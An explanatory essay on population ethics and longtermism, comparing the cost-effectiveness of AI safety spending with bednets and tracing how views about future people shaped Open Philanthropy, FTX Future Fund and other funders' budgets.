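
The same difficulty arises for duties. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that we *ought* to prioritize the far future because so much is at stake there. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* examines that step in light of the non-identity problem. An action may make the world better even though no one would have a complaint if we didn't take it.

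The argument also needs a large future population whose lives could go well or badly, and not every AI catastrophe would leave one. In a takeover, an AI system eliminates human beings or permanently suppresses them, and may then settle the stars with a workforce of other AI systems. If those systems have experiences that matter morally, they are such a population. If they don't, and human beings are gone, the takeover amounts to extinction, and its effect on the far future is bad only if missing lives count as a loss. So a person with a wide person-affecting view can keep only part of the AI estimate. Suppose that part is a tenth, and that in those cases the later population loses as much wellbeing as would be lost through extinction on the total view. The restricted figure then falls from 100 lives per $100 to 10, which is still 400 times the figure for bednets.

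Some other departures from the total view make surprisingly little difference. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite a result by Tarsney and Thomas from 2020 about theories that do not simply add up wellbeing. If enough people exist whom our choice cannot affect, the average view and several others recommend in practice what an additive theory would. The average view shows why. Suppose N people with an average wellbeing of A exist whatever we do, and we can add n people with wellbeing w. The average changes by

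n(w − A) ÷ (N + n)

and when N is very large this is almost exactly proportional to n(w − A). That is the formula for a critical-level view with A as the critical level. Numbers matter again, although adding people is good only if they live better than the average of everyone else, including everyone who has already lived.

Discounting makes much more difference. If each year's wellbeing counts for 1% less than the previous year's merely because it comes later, and population and living standards stay constant, everything after the first century makes up little more than a third of the total value of an endless future. Greaves and MacAskill describe a zero rate as close to essential to their argument and report that nearly all moral philosophers accept one.

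### The asymmetry over the long term

A person who holds the asymmetry can hardly ignore the far future, because it could contain a great many miserable lives. In the worked example from the first section, 4 billion wretched lives were enough to cancel the loss that extinction causes to people alive today. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, that is one life in 25,000. A future with a smaller share of misery than any society has ever achieved could still contain enough to outweigh the interests of everyone alive today.

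On the strict form of the view, the far future dominates the calculation, as it does on the total view, but counts against survival. The 2019 draft, citing the philosopher Teruji Thomas, notes that a person-affecting view combined with the asymmetry may treat extinction as possibly good.

Nobody can choose a future that is certain to be happy, and any action that makes survival more likely also makes it more likely that some miserable people will live. Greaves and MacAskill point out that person-affecting views, as usually stated, do not specify how to compare risky options. There are several ways to extend them, which Thomas explores. On some extensions, a future person's possible happiness can offset that same person's possible misery, so creating someone whose life will probably go well can be neutral overall. On others it cannot, and even a small chance of misery counts against creating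 the person. Either way, someone who holds the asymmetry has a strong reason to reduce the number of miserable lives in any future that does occur, so the asymmetry supports the work on how AI develops more clearly than it supports preventing extinction.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

Few people are certain about population ethics. In 2017, Greaves and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, developed an argument that starts from this uncertainty. One way to act under moral uncertainty is to treat moral views as we treat possible states of the world. For each option, we multiply its value according to each view by our confidence in that view, then add up the results.

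Suppose a donor has $1 million and is 99% confident that only people alive today count. The other 1% goes to the total view. Bednets would save 250 lives. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, the same money spent on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million. That saves 80 lives in expectation if only people alive today count. On the total view it saves a million, even with the restricted figure for the size of the future. The expected value of spending on AI is

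(0.01 × 1,000,000) + (0.99 × 80) ≈ 10,079 lives

which is 40 times the value of the bednets, although the donor is almost certain that bednets are the better choice. AI safety comes out ahead as long as the donor gives the total view a chance of at least one in 5,900. With 10²⁴ future lives, one in 59 trillion would do.

Critics object that this procedure favors whichever view assigns the largest values, almost regardless of how confident the donor is in that view or why. The total view could itself be outweighed by a theory on which each future life matters a million times as much as a present one. Anyone who gave that theory one chance in ten thousand would have to follow it over a total view held with 1% confidence. The method can also reverse the recommendation on extinction. If the donor gives 5% credence to a strict asymmetry on which future misery makes survival as bad as it is good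 on the total view, preventing extinction has negative expected value.

The calculation also assumes that saving a present life has the same value on both views, so that their numbers share a unit. That seems natural when both views are about wellbeing, but we could instead rescale each view's numbers so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on both. Each view then has influence in proportion to the donor's confidence in it, and bednets are favoured by 99 to 1. But this scale ignores the possibility that the choice is trivial on one view and momentous on the other. Moral uncertainty is a good reason not to ignore future people entirely, but it doesn't settle how far someone who doubts the total view should act on it.

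### Reasons to care about survival without counting lives

Other philosophers give reasons to reduce existential risk that do not depend on the sum of wellbeing. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, Ord adds reasons based on humanity's past, the virtues of a civilisation and humanity's possible cosmic significance. These reasons need not count it as a loss when a happy person is never born. A duty to continue what earlier generations began would be owed to people who have already lived. A civilisation that risks its own survival for a small gain can be reckless whatever the value of extra people. And if humans are the only creatures able to understand the universe, their extinction would end something rare, however many more people might have lived.

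Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick have also given accounts of why humanity's survival matters. Thorstad lists Frick among the defenders of neutrality about creating happy people, so Frick holds both views. They are consistent, since a person can want there to be readers of poetry in a thousand years without thinking that each additional reader improves the world.

These accounts give extinction an importance that does not grow with the number of future lives, which makes them easier to accept but weaker as support for strong longtermism. How much weaker depends on what the money can achieve. If we set aside the total view and count only present lives, the donor's $1 million saves 80 in expectation through AI safety and 250 through bednets. The AI safety donation has one chance in 100 million of securing humanity's survival, so that survival, valued for its own sake, would have to be worth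 at least 17 billion lives to make up the difference of 170. That is about twice the number of people alive, a high value but not an absurd one for someone who thinks extinction would be a loss of a different order. For asteroid detection at the Spaceguard Survey's rate, survival would have to be worth about 50 trillion lives. Reasons of this kind could therefore justify giving priority to a large risk that we can reduce cheaply, but not Bostrom's claim that almost any reduction in risk, however small, outranks ordinary charity.

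### If risk continues in later centuries

Thorstad instead accepts the total view for the sake of argument and asks whether the far-future benefits are as large as longtermists say. His paper describes three errors in their calculations.

One is to confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in a single period. If the chance of catastrophe in each century is r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N centuries is

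1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

which approaches certainty as N grows. This distinction lies behind his objection to Bostrom's 2013 calculation. People alive now may be able to make this century safer. They can do much less about the risk a million years from now.

The simple model in *High risk, low reward*, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r, shows how much this matters. Suppose we reduce this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Surviving the century is worth v/r, because it secures this century's value together with a chance of every later one. If f is the fraction by which we reduce the risk, the gain is

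f × r × (v/r) = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, and removing it is worth one century. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the people we save are also more likely to die out soon afterwards.

This model greatly narrows the gap between the donor's options. If each century contains ten billion lives and carries a 20% risk, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. A one-in-100-million chance of securing that survival is worth 500 lives, only twice as many as bednets would save. Strong longtermism requires the benefit to be many times larger.

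Longtermists can reply that later centuries may be more valuable than this one. *High risk, low reward* considers two versions of this reply. If value grows in proportion to time, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when r is 20%. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. The gains become huge only when r is very low, reaching about 5 million times the value of the present century in the second case when r is 0.02%. Thorstad concludes that people who think existential risk is high should usually place less value on reducing it, the opposite of what most longtermists assume.

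Thorstad also thinks it is a mistake to examine one danger as though there were no others. His example is a 2017 study of biological threats by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They assumed that spending $250 billion would lower the risk of an extinction-level biological catastrophe by 1%, and that without one, ten billion people would live on Earth at any one time for a million years. In one of their three models, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. But people who escape a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war. If the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If, in addition, the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. Even with a total risk of 1% per century, the cost in this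 model is at least $1,800. A model with a far higher rate of biological threats brings the cost down to between $13 and $50, but Greaves and MacAskill set that model aside as flawed.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermist estimates often assume the population will hold steady or grow until the planet is full, while standard demographic models imply a significant chance that it will fall well below one billion. On the total view, a century with fewer people is worth less, so reaching it is worth less too. Large numbers of digital minds could reverse this, so how many there are likely to be is one of the most important unknowns in the calculation.

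All of these results depend on what happens to risk after this century. Under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, risk falls sharply once humanity learns to manage dangerous technology, which makes surviving this century worth far more. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million per century from then on. Surviving this century then secures about a million centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 20,000 of them. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. But in an expected-value calculation, even someone who gives it a 1% chance should value the same cut at about 200 centuries, 2,000 times its value without the hypothesis.

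*Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the EA Forum, gives an extreme version of this reply. A one in 10¹⁶ chance that 10⁵⁶ people will live is enough to make the expected number 10⁴⁰, so its author sees little point in debating the size of the future. This brings back the problem of tiny probabilities that Bostrom's mugger illustrated. Acting on a 1% chance that risk will fall is much more ordinary than acting on a chance this small.

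*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, argues that Thorstad's challenge fails. It discusses the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that used a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the rate never changed, nearly all of the futures that longtermists have in mind would be very unlikely, but there is little evidence about whether it will change.

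### If smaller disasters also last

Parfit's comparison between the deaths of 99% of people and of everyone assumes that the survivors recover. Alexandrie and Eden examine that assumption using economists' models of how many children people have. Like Thorstad, they grant that more good lives make the world better.

Alexandrie and Eden start by assuming that governments mainly protect people alive now and spend on each danger until another dollar would do equal good anywhere. A donor who cares equally about all generations should then look for dangers whose long-run harm is large relative to their immediate harm. Alexandrie and Eden measure this by dividing the percentage of all lives lost in the long run by the percentage of people killed at once. For extinction, both figures are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If a disaster kills half the population but recovery later limits the long-run loss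 to 1%, the ratio is 0.02, and preventing extinction is a much better use of the donor's money. If the population instead stays at half its former level forever, the ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.

Which of these happens depends on why people have children. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a disaster have more land each, become richer and have larger families until the population recovers. The Malthusian model is the only one of the three that clearly predicts recovery, but it fits modern societies badly, since birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. If social norms determine family size instead, half as many parents have half as many children, and the population does not recover.

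The third model, which the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro developed, includes two opposing effects. A shortage of workers raises wages, so people can afford more children, but each hour spent raising a child also costs more in lost pay. With the parameter values that Alexandrie and Eden use, the population partly recovers from disasters that kill fewer than about 13% of people. After larger disasters, it eventually falls by a greater percentage than the disaster killed, and the ratio of the eventual percentage loss to the initial one is highest when about 35% die. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into the exact figures.

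A war that destroyed half of all factories and buildings along with half the population would leave each survivor with as much capital as before. Wages would not change, and in the standard economic models neither would family size, so the population would remain half as large. The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden calculate that saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000, and that giving the region enough capital to keep the amount per person unchanged costs another $40,000. If the resulting increase in population is permanent and the future contains 10²⁴ lives, each $100 adds about 275 billion lives. That is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics, but only about a quarter of their figure for AI, which Alexandrie and Eden leave out of the comparison.

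Alexandrie and Eden do not offer this as a serious estimate of what the money would do, and they have a good main reason for caution. The calculation assumes that present family decisions will keep determining population size indefinitely, even in the distant futures that supply most of the 10²⁴ lives. A civilisation that spread through space would eventually run out of land, energy or reachable galaxies. Those limits would then determine its population, as in the Malthusian model, and a disaster on Earth thousands of years earlier would have made little difference. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that such futures may dominate the calculation because they contain the most people. Their objection is therefore stronger against longtermists who expect humanity to stay on Earth than against those who share Bostrom's picture of settled galaxies.

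A version of the paper appeared in August 2025 as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, according to the EA Forum post *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, also argues that existential catastrophes are not the only events with effects on astronomical timescales, but its examples are values, institutions and distributions of power that may become permanent during the coming century. Those are closer to the cases that Greaves and MacAskill offered to readers with person-affecting views. Alexandrie and Eden's examples of bednets and capital would appeal to such readers for a different reason, because both go to poor people who are already alive.

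## Funders and careers advisers: how views about future people divided budgets

Greaves and MacAskill compared what $100 could do for malaria and for AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has had to make similar comparisons with billions of dollars. It mainly advises Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and had helped them give away over $4 billion by the time it changed its name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The money has gone to malaria prevention, campaigns against cages for hens, research on AI safety and many other causes, and there is no agreed unit for comparing them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and ran the organisation, published several accounts of how it chose among them.

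### How Karnofsky's view changed

In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) accepted that most of the good a donor does may come through effects on people not yet born. He wrote that this view drew him towards scientific research and reducing catastrophic risks, and that without it he would probably have favoured aid to the world's poor and been far more interested in animal welfare.

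He gave only limited weight to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". He saw no obvious flaw in the argument, but it relied on specific predictions about the distant future that seemed largely speculative. He also denied that accepting it would settle where to give. In his view, people who pursued tangible improvements, such as the development of the steam engine, had a far better record of helping later generations than people who acted on theories about the far future. Someone who cared enormously about the future could therefore still reasonably give to a malaria charity.

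Some of Karnofsky's doubts were about ethics. In *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead*, Beckstead argued that effects on a big enough future civilisation could outweigh short-term concerns even if creating a life is worth much less than saving one. Karnofsky agreed, but thought this pointed towards making people generally better off, for example through bednets. He said he would need to accept a premise about how creating a life compares with saving one to believe that all the value lies in whether humanity settles the stars.

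By January 2018, when Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's update on how it chose causes, he had moved towards longtermism. He still felt that improving the lives of people who will exist regardless was far more important than making a large, happy future population more likely, but he now saw good arguments on the other side. He thought there was easily a 10% chance that he would eventually come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a count of present lives would suggest. Multiplying by that 10% chance still gives a factor of at least 100 billion.

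He gave similar odds to the factual claim that if civilisation survives the next few hundred years, it could become extremely large, overwhelmingly good and much less vulnerable to catastrophe. This is close to the time of perils hypothesis, which is central to Thorstad's later objection.

### Why the money went into separate buckets

Open Philanthropy used the word "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These can include moral claims, factual claims and opinions about which kinds of evidence to trust. Its 2018 update distinguished three main worldviews. Under the longtermist worldview, a grant's value depends on how much it improves the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation. The other two concern a shorter period, roughly the next 50 years, and differ over whether animals count.

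Karnofsky described the longtermist worldview as having two conditions. The first, from population ethics, was that its holders give creating a happy person at least 1% of the weight they give to raising someone from low to high wellbeing. This is far less than the total view requires, but with enough future people it can still determine where the money goes. The second was comfort with the idea that philanthropy can appreciably change the odds of a very large and happy future. Karnofsky allowed that someone could be a longtermist without meeting the first condition, for instance by trying to prevent a future full of suffering, but he thought this was a much narrower target than reducing the odds of extinction.

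Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for not dividing its budget by estimating every grant's expected value in a single unit and funding those with the highest. It expected this method to put nearly all the money behind one worldview.

One difficulty is that the result can depend on the choice of unit. Suppose a funder is evenly split between a view on which creating a happy life is worth as much as saving one and a view on which it is worth nothing. If the unit is a life saved, a created life has an expected value of one half, so making billions of future lives possible easily outranks saving lives now. If the unit is a life created, a saved life is worth one unit on the first view and infinitely many on the second, so saving lives ranks higher, even though the funder's beliefs are the same. Karnofsky made this point by comparing chickens with humans, and thought a similar analysis applied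 to future people. He found one choice of unit more intuitive in the animal case but had no clear principle for preferring it.

Another reason is that some people reject longtermism because they distrust speculative calculations, and using such a calculation to settle their objection assumes that they are wrong. There was also the practical concern that a funder working only on catastrophic risk would rarely see whether its grants had done any good, and so would find it hard to learn from them.

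Earlier, Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), had offered an argument for spreading money even if the only aim is to maximise expected value. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, a funder could support the best opportunities with tens of millions of dollars a year, and that beyond this point ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Imagine ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a given sum does 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, it does 5 under the best. Ten times that sum spent on the best worldview yields 10 units. Spread equally over all ten, the same money yields

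5 + 9 = 14 units.

Spreading loses its advantage if the best worldview is much better than the rest. If it is k times as good, concentrating yields 2k and spreading yields k + 9, so a funder should concentrate whenever k is above nine. On the total view, numbers anything like Bostrom's make k vastly greater than nine. Karnofsky acknowledged that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. But he did not take such estimates at face value, and said he tended to think of the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable once he allowed for doubts about the whole method.

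He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would become rich. Each might promise that, if they ended up with most of the money, they would put some into the others' causes. A rich person who kept the promise would achieve perhaps half as much by their own standards, while the others would gain a great deal. The 2018 update extended the idea to people who care mostly about the far future and people who care mostly about the present. They might agree that the first group would get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be high, and less if it turned out to be low.

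### The sums that followed

These agreements helped Karnofsky justify a large longtermist share while remaining sceptical about the population ethics behind it. If powerful AI might soon transform the world and few philanthropists were trying to make it safe, longtermists had unusually good opportunities, and an agreement of this kind would give them more money. In its update, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of all available capital for longtermist work, which included AI risk, pandemics and efforts to prevent war between major powers.

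About 10% was to go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant following the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Karnofsky admitted that he had no fully satisfying argument for this. He reasoned partly that a version of himself who had never studied AI risk would distrust a funder that gave little or nothing to the poor. The rule led to a $75 million grant to GiveWell's top charities for 2017. Policy work and scientific research were each to receive at least $50 million a year, mostly for practical reasons that did not depend on a single worldview.

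For comparison, donors gave over $100 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2016, not counting gifts to GiveWell's top charities (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The longtermist share was planned as a portion of all the money the funder would eventually distribute, and some of it could be spent later. According to *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, the next question was how far to expand work on nearer-term causes and how much to reserve for later longtermist work. A view about future people could therefore reduce other budgets before any of the reserved money was spent on AI safety.

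Longterm Wiki, an independent site, estimates that the organisation has spent roughly $336 million on AI safety since 2014, or 12% of its grants, including about $46 million in 2023. The percentage implies total grants of $2.8 billion, well short of the figure announced in 2025, so the estimate probably leaves out more recent spending. The estimate suggests that AI safety received much less than the half intended for all longtermist causes together.

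Funding for global health has also grown, for reasons unconnected with population ethics. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, a 2026 post about another funder, reports that Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving, quoted in the post, explained that it expected its main donors and others to have much more to give in future and wanted to prepare good opportunities for them. It called the increase a one-off surge.

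### The reasons Coefficient Giving gives now

Open Philanthropy later sorted its work into two portfolios, Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks. *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* explains that staff tend to judge grants in the second by how much they reduce the chance of an event that "endangers billions of people". In 2018, the test had been the odds of a good long-term future for civilisation. Someone who cares only about people alive today can accept the newer test without deciding whether an unborn person's happiness counts.

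The two tests can favour different grants. A war that kills half of humanity and a disaster that kills everyone both endanger billions, and under the newer test they differ by a factor of about two in deaths. Under the older test, the difference depends mostly on whether the war's survivors recover, as in Parfit's comparison.

In its renaming announcement, Coefficient Giving justified its AI work without mentioning future generations. It wrote that AI could pose unprecedented risks and that there was only a narrow window for putting safeguards in place. It also argued that competing frontier AI companies will invest too little in safety, because they gain the immediate rewards of more capable systems while the risks fall largely on other people, and that philanthropy can fill part of that gap. This reasoning applies equally if those people are all alive now.

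The portfolio concerned with present wellbeing now includes AI too. Technion's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026), a university notice about a Coefficient Giving funding call, lists possible projects such as helping emerging economies withstand job losses from AI and preparing poorer countries to test and regulate treatments developed with it. The call gives particular attention to the global poor. These grants would fund different work from the earlier AI safety grants, and they don't show that the earlier grants had the same justification.

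Coefficient Giving still uses the older framework. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) lists dividing resources across multiple worldviews among the principles that have not changed, and *Worldview Diversification* refers to four worldviews that currently guide the organization's work. Coefficient Giving's request for proposals on AI governance, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, lists "the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" among the risks. The word "permanent" matters more to someone who also has later generations in mind, because for people alive today, losing control for the rest of their lives would be about as bad as losing it forever.

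### A careers adviser and the institutions that closed

80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on how to do good through their careers, so it affects where people work more than where money goes. Its early ranking of world problems gave great weight to future generations, which helped put the risk of human extinction near the top, and from 2016 it ranked risks from AI first. In March 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. It explained that such AI, which can do most intellectual work as well as people, could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff had expected a few years earlier. AI was already its top problem, so the announcement reflected a new forecast and did not require a new view about the value of future lives.

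The FTX Future Fund was openly longtermist. Its money came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. When it opened in February 2022, its stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and it hoped to spend at least $100 million that year. Some of the money was for organisations within effective altruism. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, lists commitments of $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. It also lists about $7 million for fellowships, prizes and similar spending at organisations connected with MacAskill, an adviser to the fund.

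FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, saying they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the businesses funding them. The collapse removed a major source of longtermist money and damaged the movement's reputation, but it has no bearing on whether the absence of future lives is a loss.

The *Radical Philosophy* essay instead argues that longtermism attracted so much money because it does not challenge the economic system that made its donors rich. That may help explain why billionaires found the philosophy appealing, but it explains less about how they divided their giving, because the essay makes much the same complaint about effective altruism's work on poverty.

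Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. Musk gave the institute £1 million in 2015 for research on the threat from AI, according to a report republished in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk's favored transhumanist institute*. The institute blamed growing administrative difficulties with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre where Greaves and her colleagues did much of the academic work on longtermism, has also closed.

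In 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, also shut down. Its parent body, EA Funds, opened a Transformative AI Fund with a new team. The outgoing managers gave reasons other than a change of philosophy, though the new name suggests one. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they had decided to step back and believed that donors had trusted them in particular. They added that few others were funding AI safety in 2017, whereas several large grant programmes now do.

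The new fund does have a narrower scope. It will support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where AI is involved. According to its launch post, it expects a small minority of its grants to go to work on the quality of the long-term future or the possible sentience of digital minds. EA Funds' page *Transformative AI Fund* suggests that people who doubt AI will be transformative or seriously risky should probably give elsewhere. Donors can make that judgment about AI without having any view on population ethics.

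### Would the same grants have followed anyway?

The EA Forum post *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that people don't need longtermism to care about risks from AI and pandemics. It says that even a fairly modest chance of an AI catastrophe could make this the most likely cause of death for a reader and their family, and that what governments spend to prevent other deaths suggests they should spend far more on preventing such a catastrophe. In the discussion below the post, one commenter argues that Open Philanthropy's work on AI safety and pandemics is hard to explain without longtermist writing, and believes that such writing significantly influenced most of the influential people in technical AI safety.

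Both sides could be right, because the disagreement is partly about history and partly about justification. Longtermist writing may have led a donor to fund AI safety even though concern for people alive today would have been reason enough.

Karnofsky's own statements are the best historical evidence. He wrote in 2014 that his views on future generations were changing which causes interested him, and in 2018 he defined the largest share of the budget in terms of long-term outcomes. He also credited effective altruism with bringing much of the case for longtermism to the organisation's attention. These ideas very likely had some effect on the overall division of money.

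The evidence is less clear about AI in particular. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky listed the importance of AI risk separately from the promise of effective altruism's people and ideas, although he called the topics interrelated. A donor can become more worried about AI because of what researchers say about the technology. Habit also affects budgets. The 2018 update favoured keeping each cause's funding fairly stable from year to year. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* attributes the movement's division into health, animals and catastrophic risks partly to what research was available and where early members lived.

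A funder concerned with the present might have made the same grants anyway. Open Philanthropy said in 2018 that the benefits to the current generation alone could justify reducing a sufficiently large catastrophic risk. Karnofsky suggested that a worldview limited to the near term and to humans might support some of this work, but he didn't say it would have supported the same amount.

Karnofsky suggested that one version of that worldview might count future generations only up to a limit of 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 million spent on AI safety would then save about 800 future lives in expectation at the lower limit and 8,000 at the higher one, compared with 250 lives if the money were spent on bednets. A funder could therefore disregard nearly all the future people Bostrom envisaged and still prefer AI safety, though not if unborn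 people counted for nothing.

For the strict version, the answer depends on how much the money reduces the risk. One commenter on the same post estimates a cost of about $9,000 per present life saved and concludes that malaria prevention is about twice as cost-effective. Another assumes that $26 billion would lower the risk by one percentage point and gets $325 per life. Neither has much evidence for the assumed reduction in risk, and the first commenter concedes that this is true of every such estimate.

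Diminishing returns make it more plausible that funders would have made the early grants even with a different view about future people. Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best work on AI risk, and the unofficial figure for 2023 is within that range. A funder concerned only with people already alive might have spent a similar amount if it thought the danger was great enough, but it would have had less reason to reserve half its capital for longtermist causes.

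The funders' private beliefs may differ from their latest public explanations. Coefficient Giving changed its name partly because it wanted to work with many more donors, who will have different values, and most of them will accept an appeal to present danger more easily. How it divides money among kinds of disaster would be better evidence of what it believes. Another commenter on the EA Forum post expects far more deaths from events that kill between 10% and 99% of humanity than from events that kill nearly everyone. If so, a funder that counted only people alive today would spend heavily on preventing disasters that leave many survivors. The post's author agrees that longtermism clearly affects how much Open Philanthropy prioritizes existential risk over these lesser catastrophes, even if it is not needed to justify working on both.

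## Lewis's 2018 calculation: what preventing extinction is worth if only people alive today count

A donor who gives no weight to future generations still has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive today. Whether preventing extinction can compete with malaria prevention on those grounds depends on the cost per life saved. Gregory Lewis (2018) roughly estimated that cost in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, responding to a common belief within effective altruism that reducing existential risk matters only if the total view is true.

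### The estimate, step by step

In 2018 the world had 7.6 billion people. Lewis took their average age to be 38 and life expectancy to be 70.5, so if everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average. The total loss would be

7.6 billion × 32.5 = 247 billion years of life.

He called this step very naive. It probably understates the loss, because people who have already reached 38 can expect to live beyond 70.5.

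Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, which is one in 10,000 each year. He then imagined a project that costs $1 billion a year and lowers the risk by a hundredth of itself. If the payments continued all century, the risk would fall from 1% to 0.99%. He borrowed the rough scale of this effect from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's study of biological threats. One year's payment lowers that year's risk by one in a million, which saves

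247 billion × 0.000001 = 247,000 years of life

in expectation, at about $4,000 each.

Lewis himself reported a range of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is higher than $4,000 because he used ranges for uncertain inputs, such as 0.5% to 2% for the share of risk that the project removes. A simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges, calculated the cost each time and averaged the results.

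Suppose the project is equally likely to remove 0.5% or 2% of the risk. A year of life costs $8,100 in the first case and $2,000 in the second, so the average cost is about $5,100. But the project saves about 309,000 years of life on average, and $1 billion divided by 309,000 is $3,200. The first figure is higher because a year of life costs so much when the project achieves little, which pulls up the average.

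A donor who wants to save as many years as possible should use the second method, dividing the money by the expected number of years saved. In Lewis's simulation that number was about 330,000, so the cost is roughly $3,000 per year saved. For this donor, his mean of $9,200 is three times the cost that follows from his own assumptions.

### A good buy, though not the best

Lewis concluded that preventing extinction is a good buy for someone with a person-affecting view, but probably not the best one. His figure compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare. For example, Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life.

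The best charities add a year of life for much less. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that its recommended programmes save a life for $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) to $5,500 (bednets). Most of those saved are young children. If a child lives another 60 years, bednets cost about $90 per year of life. Lewis's mean is about 100 times that, and the $3,000 figure is about 33 times.

Lewis thought we should be suspicious if the same cause came first on such different moral views. But he thought someone with a person-affecting view might reasonably put preventing extinction first if they believed extinction was especially likely, or easier to prevent than Lewis had assumed.

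He also thought his result mattered for people who are unsure about population ethics. Whatever weight they give person-affecting views, the overall case for preventing extinction is stronger if doing so is good on those views than if it is worthless.

### Lifland's recalculation

Four years later, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, compared several causes by their cost per life saved, counting only current lives. For AI, he used Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk over the century. He combined it with an older estimate from 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%, and assumed that the spending would last 30 years. The cost per life is then

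$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375.

Ord estimated the risk from biological threats at 3%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had assumed that $250 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk, which at Ord's estimate gives about $104,000 per life saved. They called their assumption conservative, so Lifland supposed that the spending would be about 100 times more effective and settled on $1,000. He justified this partly by noting that the same work would probably prevent deaths in smaller pandemics. For global health, he used GiveWell's figure at the time, $4,500.

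On these numbers, AI safety saves present lives at one-twelfth the cost of global health. Lifland nevertheless concluded that giving AI safety strong priority may require caring about future people. He considered the estimates so fragile that he treated causes within a factor of 10 or even 100 of each other as roughly equal. His result is therefore weaker than the 12-fold difference suggests, but it is still evidence against the claim that AI safety matters only on the total view.

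Lewis's plain multiplication implies a cost of about $132,000 per life, 350 times Lifland's figure for AI. Both count only people alive today, so the difference comes almost entirely from their factual estimates rather than their ethics. Lifland's risk is ten times as high, and removing a hundredth of the century's risk costs $3 billion in his calculation, compared with $100 billion in Lewis's. Lewis thought his numbers were at the conservative end of what people working on existential risk believed, and had already pointed out that those who used more optimistic ones would mainly be disagreeing with him about facts.

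### When the risk is larger or nearer

Lifland's calculation treats all 8 billion people alive today as potential victims, whenever the disaster happens. As one of his readers pointed out, many of them will die of other causes during the century, and the people who replace them don't count on the strictest view. If the average person has 32.5 years left and the disaster is equally likely at any time in the next 100 years, then on average only about a third of today's population will still be alive when it happens. If it happens within ten years, that average rises to about 96%.

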